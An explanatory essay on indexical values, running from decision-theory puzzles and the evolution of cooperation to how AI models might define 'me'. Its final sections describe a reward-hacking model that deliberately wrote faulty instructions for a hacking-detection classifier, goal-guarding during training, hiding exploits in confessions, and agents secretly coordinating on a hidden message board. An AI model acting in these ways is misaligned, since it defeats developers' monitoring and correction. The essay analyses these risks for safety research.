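For a physically selfish Beauty, buying is worth ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − ¾x. This is half its value to the adding agent, so both would pay up to the same price. For a psychologically selfish Beauty, buying is worth ½ − x, the same as for the averaging agent.

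Armstrong first concluded that selfish agents should pay only 1/2. Commenters then produced an argument for 2/3, and in 2014 he decided that both answers were consistent because "selfish" is only a partial description of what an agent wants. Psychologically selfish and physically selfish agents behave identically in ordinary life, where each person has one future self. They differ in cases where nobody has had to settle what "selfish" means. For example, a psychologically selfish agent would happily use a teleporter that scans her, builds a copy elsewhere and destroys the original, but a physically selfish agent might refuse.

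One critic disagreed that the choice was arbitrary, pointing out that early humans could have agreed that sparrows, crows and pigeons were birds and then argued over whether a penguin was one. Their earlier agreement wouldn't show that both answers about penguins were equally good.

Another commenter objected to one way of reaching the price of 1/2. Suppose an agent ignores worlds in which it doesn't exist and averages over everyone it might currently be. Before it learns its name, it values the ticket at 1/2. Once it learns that it is Beauty, it has one possible self on heads and one on tails. The probability that the coin landed heads and Beauty exists is 1/4, and the probability of tails is 1/2, so the agent's price rises to 2/3. The same happens if it learns that it is Snow White. A dealer could therefore buy a ticket from the agent for 55p, tell it either name, and sell the ticket back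 for 65p, so the agent would be certain to lose 10p.

Armstrong replied that this agent doesn't have a proper utility function over worlds. While it doesn't know the name of the person who exists on heads, it gives her full weight whoever she is. Once it learns the name, it gives full weight to one of the two possible people and none to the other. A consistent physically selfish agent would count each of those two worlds properly from the start and pay 2/3 throughout. A psychologically selfish one would pay 1/2 throughout, even after learning its name. The commenter accepted that the objection applied only to this way of averaging, but he remained sceptical of averaging in general.

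Averaging has some appeal when copies are exactly alike. Armstrong imagined an uploaded mind that is about to eat a chocolate bar and then stub its toe, running identically on several computers at once. An agent that adds up its copies' welfare should pay for more computers during the chocolate and fewer during the pain, although it will never notice any change. An agent that averages their welfare has no reason to pay for either.

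The ticket is a poor test of indexical values, however, because it doesn't bring the copies into conflict. They get the same offer and make the same choice, so a policy that is good for Beauty is equally good for Snow White. In the copying choice, only one copy decides, and a policy can be better for one copy than for the other. Because selfish copies have different preferences, Armstrong can't use an earlier self's commitments to work out what they would pay for the ticket. He also has to assume that agents facing the same linked decisions with the same payoffs will decide alike. He describes this as a deal that selfish agents would want everyone to follow. In his view, selfishness is "not a stable concept", because agents that can redefine it will have a reason to.

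### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy's theory of agents, infra-Bayesian physicalism, leaves more room for a self. An ordinary Bayesian agent has one probability distribution, while an infra-Bayesian agent can keep a set of distributions and choose the policy with the best guaranteed result across the set. The theory is physicalist because the agent starts with hypotheses about the physical world and about which programs that world is running, and looks for its own program among them. AIXI instead starts from its own stream of observations. The utility of Kosoy's agent depends on which programs run and what they compute.

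Some of these agents care only about their own observations, where "own" means "received by a run of this source code". Such values sound indexical, but if two copies exist, the observations of both count equally. If such an agent wants pleasant observations and faces the copying choice, it gives, because 2 units for the other run of its code are better than 1 unit for this one.

Kosoy says these agents have a sort of indexical values but not purely indexical ones. If an indexical value has to let identical agents want different outcomes, theirs doesn't qualify, because copies of such an agent always agree. Their value is narrow in the same way as the goal of a program that looks after one named woman. A designer could still use a pointer to create such a value. If she wrote "care about your own observations" into two programs with different code, they would have different goals. But the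 pointer refers to a program, and a copy of the agent is still the same program.

The agent also has to know its own source code, but people don't know theirs. Kosoy suggests that people may have something like this knowledge unconsciously, as an intuitive sense of what kind of mind counts as "you". She doesn't consider symmetrical concern for copies a defect in a model of human values, since she thinks a rational agent would precommit to it anyway.

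She is more troubled by a condition called monotonicity, which roughly means that the agent can never consider it bad for an additional program to run. The agent could prefer a pleasant experience to a painful one, but unlike many people, it couldn't prefer no experience to a painful one. Kosoy has proposed several ways around this and agrees that the problem is open. Wei Dai doubted that such an early-stage approach would turn out to be the answer. In any case, the approach doesn't help someone who wants to keep caring about herself more than about her copy.

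### Privileging the original

A commenter on Wei Dai's 2023 post suggested an agent that always serves its original instance. If it doesn't know whether it is the original or a copy, it does whatever is best for the original. The commenter wasn't sure this counted as indexical but thought it was still selfish in the everyday sense.

The idea works well in counterfactual mugging if Omega predicts by simulation. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega simulates the agent seeing tails to find out whether it would pay. An agent that sees tails is equally likely to be the simulation or the original. If it is the simulation, paying earns the original $10,000. If it is the original, paying costs $100. Paying is therefore worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 to the original. This equals the value, calculated before the toss, of a policy of paying on tails, so even an updating agent pays.

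But Omega might predict without running a simulation, for example by proving a theorem about the agent's code. An updating agent that has seen tails would then know it was the original and would refuse to pay. One reply in the discussion of MacAskill's critique was that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent may have to be conscious itself. That is a bold claim, and an updateless agent's decision doesn't depend on it, because the agent pays however Omega makes the prediction.

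In the copying choice, the original takes 1 unit, but a duplicate gives 2 units to the original. If each is equally likely to choose, the copies get 1.5 units between them on average. Ordinary selfish copies would get 1, and copies that always gave would get 2. An earlier agent that cared only about the original would be fully satisfied with this policy, but one that cared equally about both successors would give up almost half a unit to replace it with always giving.

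The duplicate remembers the original's whole life but has to treat its own pleasure as worthless. A human duplicate would probably object as soon as it learned it was a duplicate. An AI duplicate might not object if its designer had defined its goal in terms of "the original", but then its value would no longer be indexical.

There may also be no original among the copies. Armstrong's machine creates two people on tails, and neither comes first. A scanner could destroy someone and build two replacements. The commenter proposed that in such cases the agent should serve whoever the original would have named as its successor had it anticipated the situation. An original that cared about both replacements would name both, and each would then share with the other. This proposal amounts to freezing the agent's values before the copying, so it gives no answer for the machine's two people, who had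 no predecessor.

### Self-concern with fixed weights

Wei Dai has pointed out that an updateless agent can value its copies as unequally as it likes, provided the weights never change in response to what it observes. Its utility function can be a weighted sum like the one for rewound values, with a fixed weight on each individual in place of the probability of being that individual. The agent can put all the weight on machine 1, on the original, or on everything that runs its source code. Most of what people call selfishness, such as spending money on oneself instead of on strangers, fits this form as long as nobody makes copies.

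The weights can even favour a role. Suppose the agent wants the reward to go to "whichever copy gets to choose". In the copying choice, the chooser then takes the 1 unit, as a selfish copy would, but the copy that gets nothing and the earlier agent both approve. An updateless agent can therefore act like a selfish chooser if its values favoured that role before the copying.

One interpretation of updateless decision theory also allows a motive that refers to the agent itself. On this view, the agent cares only whether its action is the one that a fixed formula ranks highest, not what results from it. It pays Omega because paying is right by that formula. "I want to act rightly" is indexical in its wording, but it doesn't put copies in conflict, because each can act rightly whatever the others do.

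An updateless agent of this standard kind can't change how much it cares about each individual when it learns which one it is. Suppose someone makes two copies of a woman, then tells one of them that she will have a painful operation tomorrow while the other rests. Most people in her place would pay a great deal to swap. If she is updateless and weights the two copies equally, she won't pay anything, because swapping would leave the total pain the same.

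## How competition between agents selects for or against indexical values

An agent can be content with its values and still lose out to agents with different ones. If agents that earn more also make more copies of themselves, the values that spread will be those that help agents earn more, regardless of which values anyone would choose on reflection.

### Causal agents hidden among updateless ones

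In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai describes a population of mostly updateless agents and a few causal agents. The agents know what proportion of the population is causal but can't tell which agents are. They meet in random pairs to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and the causal agents do better.

Wei Dai gives no payoffs, so the ones here are illustrative. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The example also assumes that each updateless agent has a fixed selfish goal, such as "reward for program A", and that they all reason alike despite the different names in their goals. The share of updateless agents in the population is p.

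In this prisoner's dilemma, a causal agent always defects, because defecting gets it 2 more against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. An updateless agent treats its choice as the choice of every updateless agent. Let p be the probability that an agent's opponent is updateless. If the updateless agents all cooperate, each gets 3 against another updateless agent and 0 against a causal agent, for an average of 3p. If they all defect, each gets 1, so they cooperate when p is above 1/3. Causal agents then get 5 against an updateless agent and 1 against another causal agent, for an average of 1 + 4p.

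When p is 0.9, updateless agents average a payoff of 2.7 and causal agents 4.6. If every agent leaves offspring of its own kind in proportion to its payoff, the updateless share falls from 90% to 84%, 75%, 63%, 48% and then 31% over five generations. Their share is now below the threshold for cooperating, so the updateless agents defect too. Everyone then gets 1, so the shares stop changing. With slower selection, the decline would stop at about a third.

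Wei Dai worries that this weakens the case for updatelessness. One of the main arguments for it is that causal agents would rewrite themselves to be more updateless if they could, as they do when they expect to play against their own copies. But in this population, a causal agent that did so would lower its payoff from 4.6 to 2.7. An updateless agent doesn't want to switch either, even as causal agents displace its kind, because it reasons that if it rewrote itself, the others would do the same and they would all end up with 1.

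The causal agents gain only because updateless agents cannot tell them apart from their own kind. If updateless agents could recognise one another, they would cooperate with their own kind and defect against everyone else. They would then average 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, while causal agents would get 1, so updateless agents would spread from any starting share. They could still do better than causal agents with imperfect recognition. If they always recognise their own kind but mistake a causal agent for one of themselves with probability m, they do better when m is below 2p/(1 + 3p), which is about 49% when p is 0.9 and about 15% when p is 0.1.

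### Selection on values and on decision theory

Agents that value everyone's payoff equally would cooperate however common defectors are, even if they are causal reasoners, because cooperating always produces a higher total payoff. The total is 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator, and 5 instead of 2 against a defector. If these agents replaced the updateless agents, they would average 3p and the defectors would average 1 + 4p. The defectors' average is higher at every p, so the cooperators' share would fall towards zero instead of stopping at a third.

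| Goal | Causal agent | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | Always defects | Cooperates while p is above 1/3, then defects and stops losing ground |
| Everyone's payoff | Always cooperates and dies out | Always cooperates and dies out |

Among selfish agents, decision theory affects survival only while p is above a third. Among updateless agents, selfish ones survive at about a third, while generous ones die out. Selection against generosity is therefore more persistent here than selection against updatelessness.

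A goal can be non-indexical without being generous, though. A causal agent that wants "reward for program A" defects just like one that wants "reward for me", and they earn the same, so the game alone favors neither wording.

The wording of an agent's goal starts to matter when agents make copies of themselves. Suppose each machine earns one unit of reward per round, and a machine that holds at least one unit makes one copy of its program on a new machine. In a lineage whose goal is "the reward for me", every copy keeps its own unit, so the lineage grows from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. In a lineage whose goal is "the reward for machine 1", the other copies give their units to machine 1, so only machine 1 makes a copy each round and the lineage grows from 1 to 2, 3 and 4. If machine 1 could make one copy for each unit it received, the second lineage would also double every round.

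Selection therefore favours the indexical goal when each individual has to reproduce for itself, as most animals do. Their genes end up in bodies that nobody could have named in advance, so a pointer such as "this body" works in every generation, while a fixed description of a particular body works at most once. This may be why people have indexical values. Worker ants, which mostly leave reproduction to a queen, are closer to the lineage that serves machine 1.

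### Replies in the 2023 discussion

Several commenters on Wei Dai's post thought that the hidden causal agents were no threat to updateless decision theory. One said that it is always an advantage when others think their choices are linked to yours and you know they aren't, much like being able to cheat undetected. Wei Dai replied that no one is being tricked, because everyone knows that some agents are causal and correctly allows for them. The updateless agents still cooperate because doing so gives them a payoff of 2.7 instead of 1.

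Another commenter argued that any identifiable minority would have this advantage. Suppose everyone is updateless, but 99% of them are in blue rooms and 1% are in red rooms. The agents in red rooms might reason that their situation is different in a relevant way and that they can defect, while the agents in blue rooms keep cooperating with one another. With the payoffs above, agents in red rooms would average 4.96 and agents in blue rooms 2.97. On this view, the causal agents gain no more than updateless agents would if they were labeled "causal".

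The commenter then added that the room colours have to be part of the agents' starting standpoint. An agent that learns its colour later should judge the policy from the standpoint it had before it knew. From that standpoint, "defect if red" averages slightly less than 2.99, while cooperating in every room gets 3. So whether the minority defects depends on when the agents fixed their point of view, which is the same difficulty that arises with freezing and rewinding. The commenter also wondered what would happen if every agent had its own serial number, and whether agents with some numbers could defect without this being evidence that the others would, but nobody settled either question.

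A related reply compares two groups that can each coordinate internally but care only about their own members. A group with more than half the population does best by cooperating, whatever the smaller group does, and the smaller group then does best by defecting. The average payoffs are again 3p for the larger group and 1 + 4p for the smaller, although neither group consists of causal agents. The commenter concluded that the game favours agents that care about a smaller group.

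Wei Dai answered that the original case isn't symmetrical. With two updateless agents and one causal agent, each updateless agent meets the other one half the time. It expects 1.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates, and the causal agent gets 5. With two causal agents and one updateless agent, all three defect and get 1. A coordinating minority that grew into a majority would start to cooperate and lose its advantage, while causal agents would keep defecting. The appeal to minorities explains why a few causal agents profit, but not why updateless agents can't profit from a causal majority in the same way.

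The reply that concedes the most is that an updateless agent that cared about its evolutionary fitness could defect and do just as well as a causal agent. If it cooperates, it does so because it prefers a higher payoff now, and we shouldn't fault a decision theory for doing badly at something the agent wasn't trying to achieve.

Whether such an agent should cooperate depends on how it defines fitness. Suppose 90 agents in a population of 100 are updateless, each agent's payoff is its number of offspring, and the population can grow without limit. If the updateless agents follow the policy described earlier, they will number about 3,800 out of about 12,100 after five generations. If they defect from the start, they will still number 90 out of 100. An agent should therefore cooperate if it wants many descendants, but defect if it wants a large share of a limited supply of hardware.

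This reply shows that the decision theory isn't at fault, but it doesn't stop the process. Where space is limited, agents that don't value their share will lose it, and those that do will behave like causal agents, which leaves each of them 1.7 worse off when p is 0.9. Another commenter suggested that updateless agents might defect to discourage the existence of causal agents. That could deter designers from building causal agents, but random copying errors could still produce them.

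Kosoy's answer relies on her then-unpublished work on agents that haggle. Each agent starts by demanding the best payoff it could get, then gradually lowers its demands until some group of agents can guarantee what its members are asking for. In the three-player case, three identical hagglers all cooperate. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the others, it may defect while they cooperate. A causal agent could therefore turn itself into a slow haggler without losing anything, which would remove Wei Dai's puzzle about why it wouldn't want to change.

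Wei Dai found this plausible if the mathematics works out. But agents then compete on stubbornness instead. Kosoy says that if all three lower their demands at very different speeds, they may all end up defecting. She doesn't think any agent could do best against every opponent. In a game of chicken, for example, any sane agent swerves to avoid a rock, so the rock does better against an ideal agent than a second ideal agent would.

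### Assortment and Hamilton's rule

All of these agents meet at random. Even the unconditional cooperators that died out above can survive if there is assortment, meaning that agents interact with their own kind more often than chance would produce. Skyrms (2007) points out that this is obvious when assortment is perfect, because cooperators then meet only cooperators and defectors meet only defectors. With the payoffs used here, cooperators get 3 and defectors get 1.

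For weaker assortment, suppose that an agent meets one of its own kind with probability r and otherwise meets someone at random. If a share p of the population always cooperates, a cooperator's partner is another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)p. A defector's partner is a cooperator with probability (1 − r)p. Cooperators average 3r + 3(1 − r)p and defectors average 1 + 4(1 − r)p, so cooperators do better when

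r > (1 + p)/(3 + p).

The right-hand side is close to 1/3 when cooperators are very rare, so they can invade a population of defectors if r is above 1/3. It is close to 1/2 when almost everyone cooperates, so cooperators can resist rare defectors only if r is above 1/2. When r is between 1/3 and 1/2, the two kinds coexist. At r = 0.4, the population settles at one cooperator for every two defectors.

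This calculation scores each kind of agent by the partners it can expect given that it is that kind, just as an evidential reasoner scores each action by the outcomes it can expect given that it takes that action. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), Skyrms argues that evidential decision theory, as Richard Jeffrey set it out in *The Logic of Decision*, is the right framework for evolution when encounters are correlated. A causal reasoner ignores the correlation when it chooses, but the correlation still affects how many descendants it has.

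The biologist William Hamilton developed the best-known condition of this kind in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. In its simplest form, Hamilton's rule is that a tendency to help spreads if rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1 for identical twins. Relatedness has the same role as assortment, since it measures how much more likely the recipient is than a stranger to carry the same tendency.

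Hamilton's rule applies to the copying choice, in which the chooser can take 1 unit or give the other copy 2. Giving forgoes 1 unit and provides 2, so giving spreads if relatedness, r, is above 1/2. If choosers only ever face copies of themselves, r is 1, and a lineage that gives gets 2 units per pair while a lineage that takes gets 1. A chooser that wants "pleasure for me" takes, so competition selects against its values here. Competition would favour those values if the chooser mostly faced strangers.

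Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, ask which preferences survive when nobody can observe anyone else's, as in Wei Dai's case. Their answer is a type of agent that chooses x to maximise

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

Here π(x, y) is the agent's payoff from doing x when the other player does y, and κ, between 0 and 1, is its degree of morality. An agent with κ = 0 is purely selfish, and one with κ = 1 does whatever would be best for it if the other player did the same. Alger and Weibull conclude that the stable degree of morality equals the assortment r. A rare mutant that does x meets another such mutant with probability r and otherwise meets an ordinary member of the population, which does y, so its average payoff is (1 − r) × π(x, y) + r × π(x, x). Agents with κ = r already maximise this average, so a mutant can't do better.

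Their condition for a stable strategy also gives the thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2 if agents must either cooperate or defect outright. An earlier version of the paper, from 2012, analyzes the same game with 2 added to every payoff and lets agents cooperate with some probability. Cooperation then begins when r is above 1/4 and becomes complete at 2/3. Hamilton's rule explains these numbers, because a slight increase in cooperation lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 for every 4 it adds to the other player's among defectors, and by 2 for every 3 among cooperators.

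The formula for κ could describe a selfish evidential reasoner who thinks the other player will mirror its choice with probability κ. It could also describe someone with a moral value, which is how Alger and Weibull present it. An ordinary altruist differs from both because it adds some fraction of the other player's payoff to its own.

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, give a counterexample to the main theorem. In their game, two players put effort into a joint project whose output depends more on the larger effort than on the smaller. With r = 1/2, the supposedly stable agents each put in 1.5 and get 3.75. A mutant that randomises equally between 1.45 and 1.55 gets about 3.751, so it can invade. They repair the theorem by restricting which mutants can appear. When they allow mixed equilibria in general, they find that any stable preference leads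 to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism with a weight of r on the other player's payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, this altruist cooperates with the same probability as Alger and Weibull's agent. Competition can therefore produce the same behavior through an agent's values or through how it makes decisions, and an observer of the game couldn't tell which.

If the conduct does come from altruism, then r is also the weight each agent gives the other's payoff relative to its own. At r = 0, each agent cares only about itself. At r = 1/2, each counts the other's payoff half as much as its own, so the two can still want different outcomes. They rank all outcomes the same way only at r = 1. Partial assortment, where r is between 0 and 1, would therefore leave agents with a weaker form of indexical value.

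None of this is an established account of human morality. Akdeniz and colleagues consider the evidence mixed at best, since people's moral concern extends to strangers and people are unusually good at working out each other's preferences. The models also treat r as given, but agents that can choose their partners or copy themselves on demand can raise it.

### Lineages of copies

A whole brain emulation is a hypothetical program that models a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He argues that these groups would tend to outcompete emulations that want to go on existing as individuals.

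Much of a superorganism's advantage comes from deleting copies freely, whereas self-concerned copies would try to escape. People's productivity varies a lot with tiredness, boredom and distraction. A superorganism could save the state of an emulation at its most productive, start a fresh copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than an hour.

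The larger gains might come from experiments. A superorganism could train thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the most capable as the basis for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could test changes to the emulation software the same way, even though most changes would probably leave a copy impaired or mentally ill. It could also exhaustively test the loyalty of copies made from a saved state and, if they passed, run as many more from that state as it needed. Members would agree to deletion after a limited time, before experience changed their values.

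Shulman expects competition to make even a modest advantage decisive. As long as emulations earn more than their hardware costs, someone will make more of them, until wages fall to the price of the hardware. Suppose an ordinary emulation earns 10 units a day on hardware that rents for 10. If a superorganism can earn 12 on the same hardware, it can offer up to 12 in rent, and the ordinary emulation can no longer afford the hardware. Shulman's abstract for a talk that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extends the argument to intelligent programs in general. Developers today, however, shape such programs mainly through training.

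The willingness to sacrifice oneself could come from several sources. People who believe that survival depends on psychological continuity might regard being deleted and replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers in which over a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teletransportation, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. He adds that this concerns a person's future selves, not copies made from the same ancestor. Someone with a narrower view of her identity might still give her life for a cause, as a soldier does, and a copy of her would presumably do the same.

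An emulation without any of these attitudes might still want to instil them. Shulman describes an individual, A, who cares only about her own future selves. If she makes two copies, B and C, and cares about them equally, she will probably get more of what she wants by making them care equally about each other too. The earlier agent in the copying choice is in the same position. Here the agent's own reasons and competition favour the same outcome, which they didn't for the updateless agents among hidden defectors.

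The argument depends on consent being valuable. If hardware owners can delete unwilling copies, a firm could get most of the same productivity from self-concerned emulations, and competition would select less strongly against self-concern. Willing copies would still have an advantage in war and where nobody can supervise them. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism could soon replace the members it lost.

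Shulman's prediction also depends on an unregulated market or rivalry between states. A government could limit copying or break up large lineages, though he thinks the economic cost would put it at a disadvantage against states that didn't. He warns that under unchecked competition, lineages might adopt changes that raise output but risk insanity or altered values. Selection against concern for oneself could also remove much else that people care about.

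Even a perfectly united superorganism needn't care about anyone outside it. Its members share an aim, so they don't conflict with one another, but their relation to a rival lineage with its own aim is the same as program A's to program B. The lineage can also split. If its members want "the good of my lineage" and one group starts saving and copying its own members separately, the two groups may come to mean different things by "my lineage". A goal such as "the good of everything descended from saved state 1" would still give both groups the same aim.

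Agents that share a goal would still be vulnerable to a small group that had quietly stopped sharing it. Such a group could benefit from the others' sacrifices and make none, like the causal agents in Wei Dai's population. Frequently deleting agents and restoring them from a saved state would limit the time the group had to spread, but only if someone made sure that its members were deleted and restored too.

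## What training and current evidence suggest about AI models

Developers already run many copies of the same AI model. A large language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and each new conversation starts another instance with the same weights. If the model had the goal "what is good for me", every instance would have it too. Whether the instances came into conflict would depend on what "me" refers to.

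### What "me" could refer to

*The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, considers three answers to the question of what counts as an individual AI: a single conversation, everything that runs on the same weights, and the whole model family. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest a fourth, which is that a user is talking to something like a character in a story. They think a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, as it learns to predict a huge body of text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

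The same weights can produce more than one character, and a developer can train new weights to produce an existing character. The four answers therefore lead to different wishes, for example when a developer plans to replace a model with a newer version.

| What "me" refers to | Who can be in conflict | What replacement by a newer version means |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | Two conversations with the same model | A loss only if it cuts this conversation short |
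| The weights | Two models with different weights | A loss |
| The character | Two characters, even on the same weights | No loss if the new version has the same character |
| The model family | Models from different families | No loss |

Only the first answer reliably leads to a rivalry like the one between programs A and B. If "me" means the weights, all instances of a model have the same goals, as copies of Kosoy's agents do.

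Evidence about which answer fits a real model can come from how the model describes itself, what it does, and what it values, and these can disagree. A model may describe itself as one being spread over many conversations because its training text described AI systems that way, but still choose whatever scores best in the current conversation. It may also help another instance because training rewarded helping, without valuing that instance's success.

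Self-descriptions are the easiest evidence to collect, but they may reveal little about values. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* reports that models given self-contradictory accounts of who they were could still prefer those accounts when later offered coherent ones. Earlier models often failed to notice the contradictions, but a weaker form of the pattern also appeared in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. If a model will keep a contradictory account of itself, its attachment to a coherent one is weak evidence of a settled goal.

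### Reward for one episode or for many

After pretraining, developers train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task (an episode), a grader scores the attempt (the reward), and an algorithm makes the actions that led to a high score more likely. A model trained this way might come to want reward itself, in which case it matters whose reward it wants. An on-episode reward-seeker wants reward only for the current episode, while a beyond-episode reward-seeker wants it for a wider self, such as every instance with the same weights.

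A group of AI safety researchers argued in 2026 that models may begin reinforcement learning with a wide sense of self. Pretraining text usually refers to an AI in the singular, by the name of the model, as if one individual were having all its conversations. Developers may strengthen this wide sense of self through character training, which gives a model a consistent personality across instances. If such a model starts to pursue reward, "reward for me" may mean reward for all of its instances.

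In one experiment, researchers built a model that reward-hacks, or gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading. When asked to write instructions for a classifier that would detect reward hacking and other worrying reasoning, the model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier subtly and wrote faulty instructions. The classifier wasn't going to run on that episode, so the sabotage couldn't raise the episode's reward. Alex Meinke, an AI safety researcher, considers the result mild evidence that the model valued reward in a partly non-indexical way, wanting future instances to get reward easily.

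The evidence is limited because the researchers set out to produce a reward-hacking model, although they used environments from production training. The sabotage also has other possible explanations. If Marks and colleagues are right about characters, training a model to cheat may select a character who cheats, and that character might sabotage a cheating detector out of habit or spite. The sabotage had effects beyond the episode, but this doesn't show that the model was adding up reward across instances.

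### Training in which episodes interact

A model with a wide self earns less reward than it could when helping another instance means giving up some of its own. Suppose two instances face a version of the copying choice while working on different parts of the same software project. One of them can use its remaining effort to improve its own part and earn 1 unit of reward, or to fix a problem for the other instance, which would then earn 2.

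If developers grade each part separately, the instance that helps gets no reward for helping. The 2 units of reward go to the other instance's episode, so the algorithm reinforces whatever that instance did. Over many episodes, the model becomes less inclined to help. The researchers expect developers to grade parts separately because a score for the whole project gives noisier feedback on any particular action.

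A model with a wide self could avoid this pressure by goal-guarding. It would behave during training as an on-episode reward-seeker does, so that training had no reason to change its goal, and act on its wider goal later. The method of grading therefore determines whether the different kinds of model can be told apart at all:

| Kind of model | Each part graded separately | Both instances get the project's total reward |
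|---|---|---|
| On-episode reward-seeker | Takes 1 unit | Helps |
| Beyond-episode reward-seeker that doesn't guard its goal | Helps, and training discourages it | Helps |
| Beyond-episode reward-seeker that guards its goal | Takes 1 unit during training | Helps |

When both instances receive the total, even a model that cares only about its own episode will help, because helping raises its reward from 1 to 2. This training can therefore produce a very cooperative model without giving it any concern for other instances.

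A technique called confessions creates a similar conflict. After the main episode, developers reward the model in a separate episode for an honest account of what it did. A beyond-episode reward-seeker that had exploited a flaw in the grading might hide this and score worse on the confession, because developers who learned of the flaw could fix it and reduce future rewards. Developers might not use confessions to fix flaws, but it could be hard to convince a model of that.

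The wider goal can also divert a model from its task. A model whose goal includes reward in future episodes might try to influence the grader or leave hints for later instances. These attempts take effort, and a monitor will sometimes catch and punish them, so they lower the current episode's reward even when they raise reward in later ones.

This pressure doesn't exist if episodes are fully isolated, because an instance then has no opportunity to help another. The researchers thought that training in early 2026 mostly lacked interactions between instances, but expected them to become more common as developers trained models to work together. Redwood Research's *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* reaches a similar conclusion about incentives far outside the training episode. These incentives will probably not conflict with the local ones, so training may not determine whether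 a model cares about them.

Selection in training differs from selection in the population of causal and updateless agents, where whole agents reproduced. The training algorithm adjusts a single set of weights, which every later instance uses. Training can therefore make each instance of a model care only about itself, even though the instances never competed to reproduce.

### Whether a wide self would survive

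If a model starts reinforcement learning with a wide self and training penalises this, training might narrow the model's goal or teach the model to protect it from change. The researchers give several reasons to expect narrowing. To protect a goal, a model has to understand the pressures on it, plan around them and carry out the plan reliably, and training may change the goal before the model learns to do this.

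A beyond-episode reward-seeker also has particular trouble guarding its goal. It differs from an on-episode reward-seeker only in scope, so a small change to the weights may be enough to turn one into the other. It would only need a new idea of who "me" is, whereas a model that wanted paperclips would need a new goal. A beyond-episode reward-seeker is also tempted to act on its goal during training, because it can get more of what it wants right away, for example by covering for another instance in a confession. Each time it does so, it creates another opportunity for training to remove the goal. A paperclip maximiser can't make any paperclips in training, so it has no reason to take risks there.

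Some beyond-episode reward-seekers wouldn't try to protect their goal from change. If a model cares about all its instances but only for the next few hours, a change that takes effect next week wouldn't affect anything it cares about.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also argues that training might turn a model that seeks reward only as a means to some long-term goal into one that seeks reward for its own sake. The first kind of model needs extra reasoning to check whether seeking reward is still the best strategy. In training it always is, so this reasoning never changes what the model does and might disappear.

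Other considerations favour the wide self. Reward-seekers already have to model how graders and monitors work, which is much of what goal-guarding requires. Developers also test models before release and reject those that behave badly. A beyond-episode reward-seeker has a reason to pass these tests because it wants later instances to run. An on-episode reward-seeker doesn't care whether it is released and may reveal itself, so testing could filter out the narrower kind.

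The goal may also drift after release. Slightly widening what counts as "me" barely affects what a model does within one episode, so the model has little reason to resist the change. Instances that leave notes for one another could push each other toward a still wider "me". The researchers also speculate that a model might reflect on its values and decide that the line between episodes is arbitrary, which is the thought that leads some people to rewind their values.

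For models in the near future, and considering only these three kinds of reward-seeker, the researchers give the following tentative probabilities:

| Kind of model | Probability |
|---|---|
| On-episode reward-seeker | 55% |
| Beyond-episode reward-seeker that guards its goal | 25% |
| Beyond-episode reward-seeker that doesn't | 20% |

These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and they don't cover how likely a model is to be a reward-seeker in the first place. The researchers lean only slightly towards the narrow kind, with 45% on the two wider kinds together. They favour it because they doubt that near-future models will be good at protecting their goals, think a model's concept of itself is easy to change, and expect some interaction between episodes. They also mention that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally expresses concern about a conversation ending, as if it partly identified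 with the instance. This is evidence of how the model describes itself, so it only weakly supports a claim about its values.

### Delegation to other instances

Meinke doubts two arguments for expecting indexical goals. The first is based on pretraining, but he thinks pretraining could just as well favour goals about the real world over goals about what happens within a single episode. The second is that training several agents together forces each to look after itself. He finds this plausible but thinks that another kind of training has the opposite effect, and that developers currently do substantially more of it than of adversarial training.

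Meinke considers an agent whose task is too large for one context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The agent may hand parts of it to subagents, which are further instances of itself. It may also go through compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier text and the model continues from the summary. In both cases the work goes better if each instance treats the others' progress as its own. He suggests that this could lead a model towards a goal shared across instances.

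The habit could persist outside the setting that produced it. If a developer later assigns one instance to check another's work, the checker might still treat the other as a colleague on the same task.

However, delegation may produce a self that includes only some of the instances sharing the same weights. If the grader scores the whole task, all the instances working on it are in effect part of one episode. An on-episode reward-seeker would cooperate with all of them but be indifferent to instances on other tasks. Its "me" would mean something like "this team", so two teams with identical weights could be rivals, just as A and B are. Finding out whether delegation had produced a model-wide goal would require testing how instances treat members of a different team when helping them reduces their own team's reward.

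Compaction raises the same question about time. An instance that writes an accurate summary for its continuation might value that continuation's success as its own, or only the completion of the task. In normal use, both motives lead to the same summary. They would lead to different choices if the instance could get the task done sooner by handing it to an unrelated agent and shutting down.

### The agents that shared a message board

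In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Each instance was supposed to work independently, but about 1,200 found one another on a hidden message board and worked together, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

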